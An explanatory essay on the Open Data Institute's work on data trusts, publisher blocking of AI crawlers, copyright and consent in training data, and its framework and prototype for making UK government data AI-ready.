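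Some workshop participants thought the term "data trust" should apply only to the bottom-up kind. Hardinges objected that this ties a legal device to one of its possible uses. He has a point, because a group of food companies that distrust one another could also benefit from an independent trustee. But data holders who design a trust can choose its purpose and first trustees, so the people the data is about have good reason to ask whose interests it will serve.

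### Was there any demand?

When the pilots ended, the Open Data Institute announced that it had found "huge demand" from organisations around the world to explore data trusts. Exploring an idea takes little commitment, however, and the food waste pilot suggests that interest can fade quickly once participants have to give up their time. By 2020 Hardinges accepted that much of the demand was "top down", coming from high-level proposals to fix big problems such as the imbalance of power between companies and individuals. He wanted research on two questions that would have been useful to ask before the pilots: whether people who already contribute data feel that fiduciary duties are missing, and whether anyone is willing and able to be a trustee.

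If data holders don't want trusts, a government could impose them. A British panel on digital competition suggested in March 2019 that data trusts might help open up markets. The writer Evan Malmgren went further and proposed that the state let an independent trust seize users' data from platforms that it judges anticompetitive. The ODI's pilots relied on volunteers, so they provide little evidence of how a compulsory trust would work.

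The ODI also commissioned an assessment from the consultancy London Economics. *Independent assessment of the Open Data Institute’s work on data trusts*, published on 16 April 2019, about two weeks after the pilots finished, examines the economic case, including the market failures that discourage organisations from sharing data and the contribution that data trusts might make to productivity and AI. No trust had opened, so the economists could assess the reasoning behind data trusts but had no benefits to measure. Somebody would have to run a trust for several years and compare it with an ordinary contract to find out whether trustees share data more widely or more fairly.

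### After the pilots

Interest in data trusts continued, mostly in reports and proposals. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Data Trust* (2021) sets out possible legal structures and rules for a trust in the food industry. The University of Exeter described the proposal as "not a data trust itself" but a mechanism to manage data trusts. There were not yet any data trusts for it to manage. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), written with the government's AI Council, treats trusts as one of three options, alongside cooperatives and arrangements based on contracts or companies.

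International work found a similar gap between the idea of data trusts and their use. The ODI and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, gathered the experiences of 45 practitioners and researchers for GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit*. The projects they studied used companies, foundations and cooperatives as well as trusts. GPAI's later report, *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, looks back on five years of attention from policymakers and still calls for further work before data trusts can make progress in practice.

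By 2025–26, data trusts had not become the standard way for AI developers to get data, as Hall and Pesenti had hoped they would. In June 2025 the government withdrew its 2019 account of the pilots, possibly as routine housekeeping, and it now plans to provide access to public-sector data through a National Data Library. The Open Data Institute still publishes its research on data trusts, but it describes them as only one way to share data and directs people who want to do so to its work on data institutions.

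## How have these ideas been applied to data for AI?

In November 2023, the ODI launched a research programme on "data-centric AI". AI engineers already used the term to argue for paying more attention to the data that goes into models. The ODI widened it to include the tools, standards, practices and communities around that data. The ODI says the McGovern Foundation gave $250,000 for the launch and related research, and also lists the British government's technology department among the funders.

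The programme has three aims, which its founder, Elena Simperl, restated in *No data, no AI* in 2026: to make data AI-ready, to make it available to more than a few organisations, and to have AI systems use it responsibly. Data is AI-ready when its quality, description and technical delivery let AI systems find, interpret and use it. Availability and responsibility conflict most over web text, because the easiest way to make it available to every developer is to let them all copy it without asking.

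### Who can still copy the web?

Developers of large AI models get much of their training data by scraping, which means automatically copying web pages. Many rely on Common Crawl, an archive of scraped pages that anyone can download. It held over 300 billion pages by early 2026, according to *Rethinking AI data*.

In 2024 the ODI argued that public web data was becoming harder to obtain. Publishers had begun to block crawlers, the programs that copy their pages, often to protect their intellectual property and potentially to sell private licences to AI companies. Rich developers can cope because they already have large stores of data and can afford licences and lawsuits, unlike start-ups and university laboratories. The ODI feared that a few companies would therefore build the next generation of models on closed datasets, and that outsiders would lack the public data to test them. Researchers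 who use Common Crawl for other purposes, such as studying censorship, would also lose data.

The ODI reported in 2024 that nearly 14% of the most popular websites blocked Common Crawl. In the closest later equivalent, the scraping company Thunderbit (2026) found that 16.3% of 7,248 leading sites did so. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* puts the figure at 7.3% of 11,100 sites, while *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news standards body IPTC, puts it at 41.3% of the sites it checks. Among the top news sites in Britain and the United States, it is 75%, according to a count reported by Search Engine Journal. These figures show that blocking depends heavily on the kind of site, but the samples differ too much to show how fast it has grown since 2024.

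Popular sites block AI crawlers more often than obscure ones. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 25.2% of the top thousand sites fully blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 10.6% of the top million. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. Ten of the 14 most popular misinformation sites set no limits. A developer who respects every block could still collect an enormous amount of text, but it would contain less good journalism and a higher proportion of misinformation.

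Most of these blocks are only requests. A site lists the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt, and Common Crawl has promised to obey it. Other companies can ignore the file or get the pages from a third party, as Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI* points out. So the blocks most affect the developers who respect them.

### A news article on the spectrum

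A local newspaper might report a court case on its website with no paywall, but with terms that forbid copying for AI. Anyone can read the article, but without an open licence it counts as shared data on the spectrum, like the Twitter feed, and is typical public-access data. The spectrum is useful here because it keeps developers from treating "publicly available" data as "open".

The Data Spectrum doesn't settle whether an AI developer may use a newspaper article that names a defendant. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) points out that one article can be both a copyrighted work and personal data. The newspaper can object on copyright grounds, and the defendant can object because the article contains their personal data. If the newspaper adopted an open licence, that would remove only its own objection.

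The law can also give permission without a licence. In the United States, a court decided in 2025 that Anthropic's training on copyrighted books was fair use, although it condemned the company for pirating copies. European Union copyright law lets research organisations analyse works to which they have lawful access, including to train AI, and lets companies do the same unless the rights holder has opted out. Copyright might therefore allow a university in Paris, but not a company in the same city, to train on our court report without a licence, even though the report has the same place on the Data Spectrum for both.

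Opting out is difficult. Constantin and colleagues think a good system would cover all AI crawlers at once, apply to individual works, follow a common standard and let the owner set conditions such as payment. Robots.txt meets few of these requirements, since a publisher has to name each crawler and can't state terms for AI. Newer formats meet more of them, but developers haven't agreed on one. A newspaper that blocks all crawlers also risks disappearing from search results and chatbot answers.

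### Free access, consent or payment

The case for broad access is partly about competition and partly about scrutiny. If only three companies can afford the archives of the major newspapers, nobody else can build a rival model or check what existing models learned from them. The ODI also cites Creative Commons' concern that restrictions could reduce shared knowledge overall.

Rights holders object that AI companies are making money from work they didn't pay for. Constantin and colleagues count more than 50 lawsuits, and mention a silent album that 1,000 British musicians released in protest. The people described in the data have a different complaint, about the use of their personal information. Researchers found identity documents, CVs and information about children in CommonPool, a dataset of scraped images. Paying these people wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because European data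 protection authorities hold that personal data is not a commodity to trade. The people affected would need control over how their data is used, or at least a way to object.

I think the ODI's argument is good against exclusive deals but weaker against payment itself. It shows that small developers suffer when they must negotiate access privately with each publisher, but it doesn't follow that journalists should give them their work for free. Licences with published terms, like those Starks proposed in 2019, would at least let a university see the price, and publishers could charge researchers less than they charge Google. The ODI has since moved in this direction, calling in an update for a "fair exchange" between data producers and those who train models on their data. It noted that Google's deal with Reddit was reportedly worth $60 million a year.

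The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has also looked for alternatives to scraping. Its report on intellectual property (OECD, 2025) analyses scraping and how governments and courts have responded to it. *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training*, also from the OECD, sorts the main ways of collecting training data because each has different effects on developers, rights holders and the people the data describes.

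Constantin and colleagues wrote their report for the OECD's wider expert community, but it isn't an official OECD position. They interviewed 25 data holders, developers and other experts, held two workshops and reviewed the available tools. They found that licences give legal clarity but require complicated contracts. Techniques that let a developer learn from data without seeing it require a lot of computing power. Attribution systems, which would trace a model's output back to particular works and pay their owners, are impractical at scale. This is a problem for the report's definition of fairness, which gives data holders a share of the value in proportion to their contribution, because nobody can yet measure that contribution. They conclude that no single tool is enough and propose experiments with actual data holders.

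### Data from other places

The ODI's three proposals to the incoming British government in 2024 largely avoided the dispute over scraping and were mostly about finding other sources of data.

One ODI proposal was to fund large, well-made datasets for AI and protect those that already exist. Its examples include Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text, and Common Voice, a set of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Such datasets belong at the open end of the spectrum. The proposal on public-sector data covers the whole spectrum, since the ODI wanted better use of the state's "open, shared and closed data". For example, a tide table could be open, while a tax record would at most become shared. For private-sector data, the ODI suggested building on schemes like Open Banking, which would move data from closed to shared without publishing it.

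INSIGHT, a British collection of more than 25 million retinal images, sits in the middle of the spectrum. Researchers use the images to develop AI that diagnoses degenerative disease. Opening them to everyone would expose patients to risks they never accepted, but keeping them closed inside each hospital would waste them, so a participatory panel makes decisions about access. Developers who want the scans can apply to that panel, whereas those who want a million news articles from thousands of publishers have no equivalent body to ask. INSIGHT isn't a general replacement for scraping, because a panel can consider applications for one collection of eye scans but not for every page on the web.

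The National Data Library raises a similar problem. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised the library as a way to bring public-sector data together, partly for AI. *How an AI-ready National Data Library would help UK science* (2025), which sets out the ODI's design, suggests starting with data.gov.uk, health sources such as INSIGHT, and the catalogues of archives and museums. Access to INSIGHT's eye scans needs to be controlled, which is hardly necessary for museum catalogues. If INSIGHT joined, the government would have to decide whether INSIGHT's panel could still refuse access.

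### What do AI models know about government data?

In February 2025 the ODI described two experiments on whether the British government was already a useful source of data for AI. In the first, researchers removed government web pages from several models using "machine unlearning", which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain text. They then asked the models questions that a citizen might ask. The models' inaccuracy rose by 42.6%, and some gave wrong advice about who can claim Child Benefit. Unlearning is a rough substitute for training a new model without the pages, and it may also damage related knowledge, so I trust the direction of this result more than the exact number.

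The second experiment was about statistics on data.gov.uk, the government's open data portal. Common Crawl had copied 13,556 of the portal's pages by April 2024, so developers had access to at least some of its content. Yet across 195 queries, the models gave the correct official figures only five times.

The ODI blamed the way the government publishes data. Common Crawl doesn't fully support the technologies that portals use to describe their datasets, so much of the content may never reach a model. This is plausible but probably not the whole explanation. *Governments as data providers for AI*, by the ODI researcher Neil Majithia, reports that the models couldn't reliably recall the statistics even when newspapers such as the Guardian had printed them. Models may be bad at memorising individual figures, however the figures are published. If so, it would be better for an AI system to look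 up a statistic when somebody asks for it, and it matters most that the system can find and read the right file.

### Open but unusable

A file can be legally open and still be hard for a program to read correctly. Suppose a council publishes its road accident data under the Open Government Licence, but as a scanned document, with dates that put the day first one year and the month first the next. A program might fail to read the scan, or it might read it but record a 3 April accident as 4 March without anyone noticing.

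The ODI developed a framework in spring 2025 to help publishers avoid such problems. Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues (2026) explain in *An actionable framework for AI-ready data* that the best-known existing guidelines, the FAIR principles, set out the goal of making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but not how to achieve it. The ODI based its framework on earlier research, interviews with five experts and its own experience, and grouped the advice under three headings.

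| Part | What the publisher should do | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Use standard formats and consistent terms, reveal imbalances, remove identifying details | A model treats "USA" and "United States" as two countries |
| Metadata | Attach a machine-readable description with the data's origin, limits and licence | A developer doesn't know that a survey mostly missed rural areas |
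| Infrastructure | Offer a good portal, direct access for software, and a record of versions | Nobody can tell which figures a model learned from |

The parts depend on one another. Letting software access data directly, usually through an interface called an API, helps little if the columns aren't explained, and even a perfect file is useless if nobody can find it.

When the ODI (2025) checked ten open datasets against the framework, only Common Corpus used Croissant, a format that describes datasets to machine-learning software. Some had no API, which the ODI thinks matters because the API for one of the ten, on NHS prescriptions in England, received 6.3 million requests in 2023, compared with 300,000 manual downloads. These figures overstate the difference in demand, since one program can send thousands of requests. The ten datasets also came from the ODI's collection of open-data success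 stories, so many people had managed to use the other nine without Croissant.

The framework is mainly technical, which limits what we can infer from the label "AI-ready". In December 2025 the ODI added a fourth part on governance, asking publishers to name the people responsible for a dataset, provide a contact, explain how to get access and write their policies in a form that software can apply. The ODI considered also asking whether the governance was responsible, but decided against it because people disagree about what "responsible" means. Anonymised records of warehouse workers' movements could therefore be AI-ready even if the workers had objected to the tracking, so the programme needs another test for its aim of responsible use.

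The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* cites the ODI's definition of AI-ready data and says that an AI-ready dataset needs context and governance as well as a suitable format.

### A small National Data Library

In March 2026 the ODI tested the framework by building a prototype called NDL-Lite. The ODI's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* explains that the team collected open data from six government sources, restructured it to fit the framework and published the result with its code. Horton (2026), in *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI*, reports that the prototype contains more than 100,000 datasets. Simperl, in *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, describes it as 38 gigabytes and over 100,000 files. Simperl's description is safer because one dataset can contain many files.

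The team then gave realistic tasks to AI agents, which can search for data and analyse it by themselves. One agent combined official data on electric vehicle chargers with transcripts of parliamentary debates and, in under a minute, produced a short report on business opportunities in rural charging. This shows that the data can be combined quickly, but not that the report was good.

Crime statistics were harder to use. A search found many files with promising titles, but many were releases by individual local authorities that nobody could combine or compare. An important Home Office dataset on data.gov.uk dated from 2018, and the team couldn't get the newer version through the Office for National Statistics (ONS) API. ONS economic statistics were easy to use, even without metadata, because they had clear titles and a consistent structure. Where government data was hard to use, agents turned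 to news articles or commercial databases.

This is better evidence for the framework than the memory test was, because the obstacles were visible and fixable. Still, the ODI designed the framework, built the prototype and chose the tasks. To learn how much AI-ready data improves answers, somebody would have to give agents the same questions with the original and the restructured files, and compare the errors.

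The official library has more money but has produced less. The UK government's *National Data Library* (2026), a progress report from January, says the plan has over £100 million in funding. Computer Weekly's *UK government’s National Data Library works up steam* reports that the technology department consulted the ODI during a first phase of research and pilots. By 2026 the government was presenting the library on data.gov.uk. According to *About the National Data Library*, the old portal remains there as a "directory", and officials are still fixing errors in its data and navigation. Simperl wants Europe's Data Labs to help turn the data behind new kinds of AI into a public resource, but knows of no British equivalent, as the library is "growing closer to data.gov.uk". Still, given the trouble with crime statistics, repairing the old portal seems a sensible place to begin.

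### The ideas abroad

The international body GPAI adopted only some of the ODI's ideas. In 2020 it commissioned the ODI and the Aapti Institute to study data trusts, with a focus on AI and climate action. At the time, the ODI was adding fiduciary duty to its definition of a data trust. After seeing the study's results, GPAI's experts instead recommended a wider range of bottom-up data institutions that wouldn't need trustees with fiduciary duties.

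Researchers applied these ideas in Cameroon to data about people displaced by climate change around Lake Chad. Local organisations lacked money to collect data and access to what others had collected, and the main groups involved didn't trust one another. With members of the peer network that the ODI ran with Microsoft, the researchers developed a questionnaire that lets an organisation rate how trustworthy its data practices are and suggests improvements. It uses the ODI's distinction between being trusted and being trustworthy, which is useful in Cameroon because an organisation could score well and still not be trusted by displaced families. In a separate project, GPAI published a checklist in November 2024 for governments deciding whether to share data with AI developers.

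In September 2026 the ODI and the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data launched Data Foundations for AI to help governments prepare their data, skills and institutions for AI in public services. At the launch in New York, some participants asked whether those foundations should include ways for citizens, especially marginalised groups, to shape decisions about data. The ODI's *The infrastructure we can’t afford to overlook in the race for AI* accepts that this "community infrastructure" can matter as much as technical standards, but leaves open how explicitly it should be part of the project. The ODI also warns that governments can't hold a consultation before every decision.

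INSIGHT's panel shows that participation can work for one collection with a clear medical purpose. It's harder to say who would sit on a panel for a whole government's data, where a hospital, a tax office and a start-up might all be interested in the same records. The AI-ready framework doesn't help with this yet. It calls for publishers to provide a contact for data users, but none of its four governance criteria gives a say to the people the data describes.
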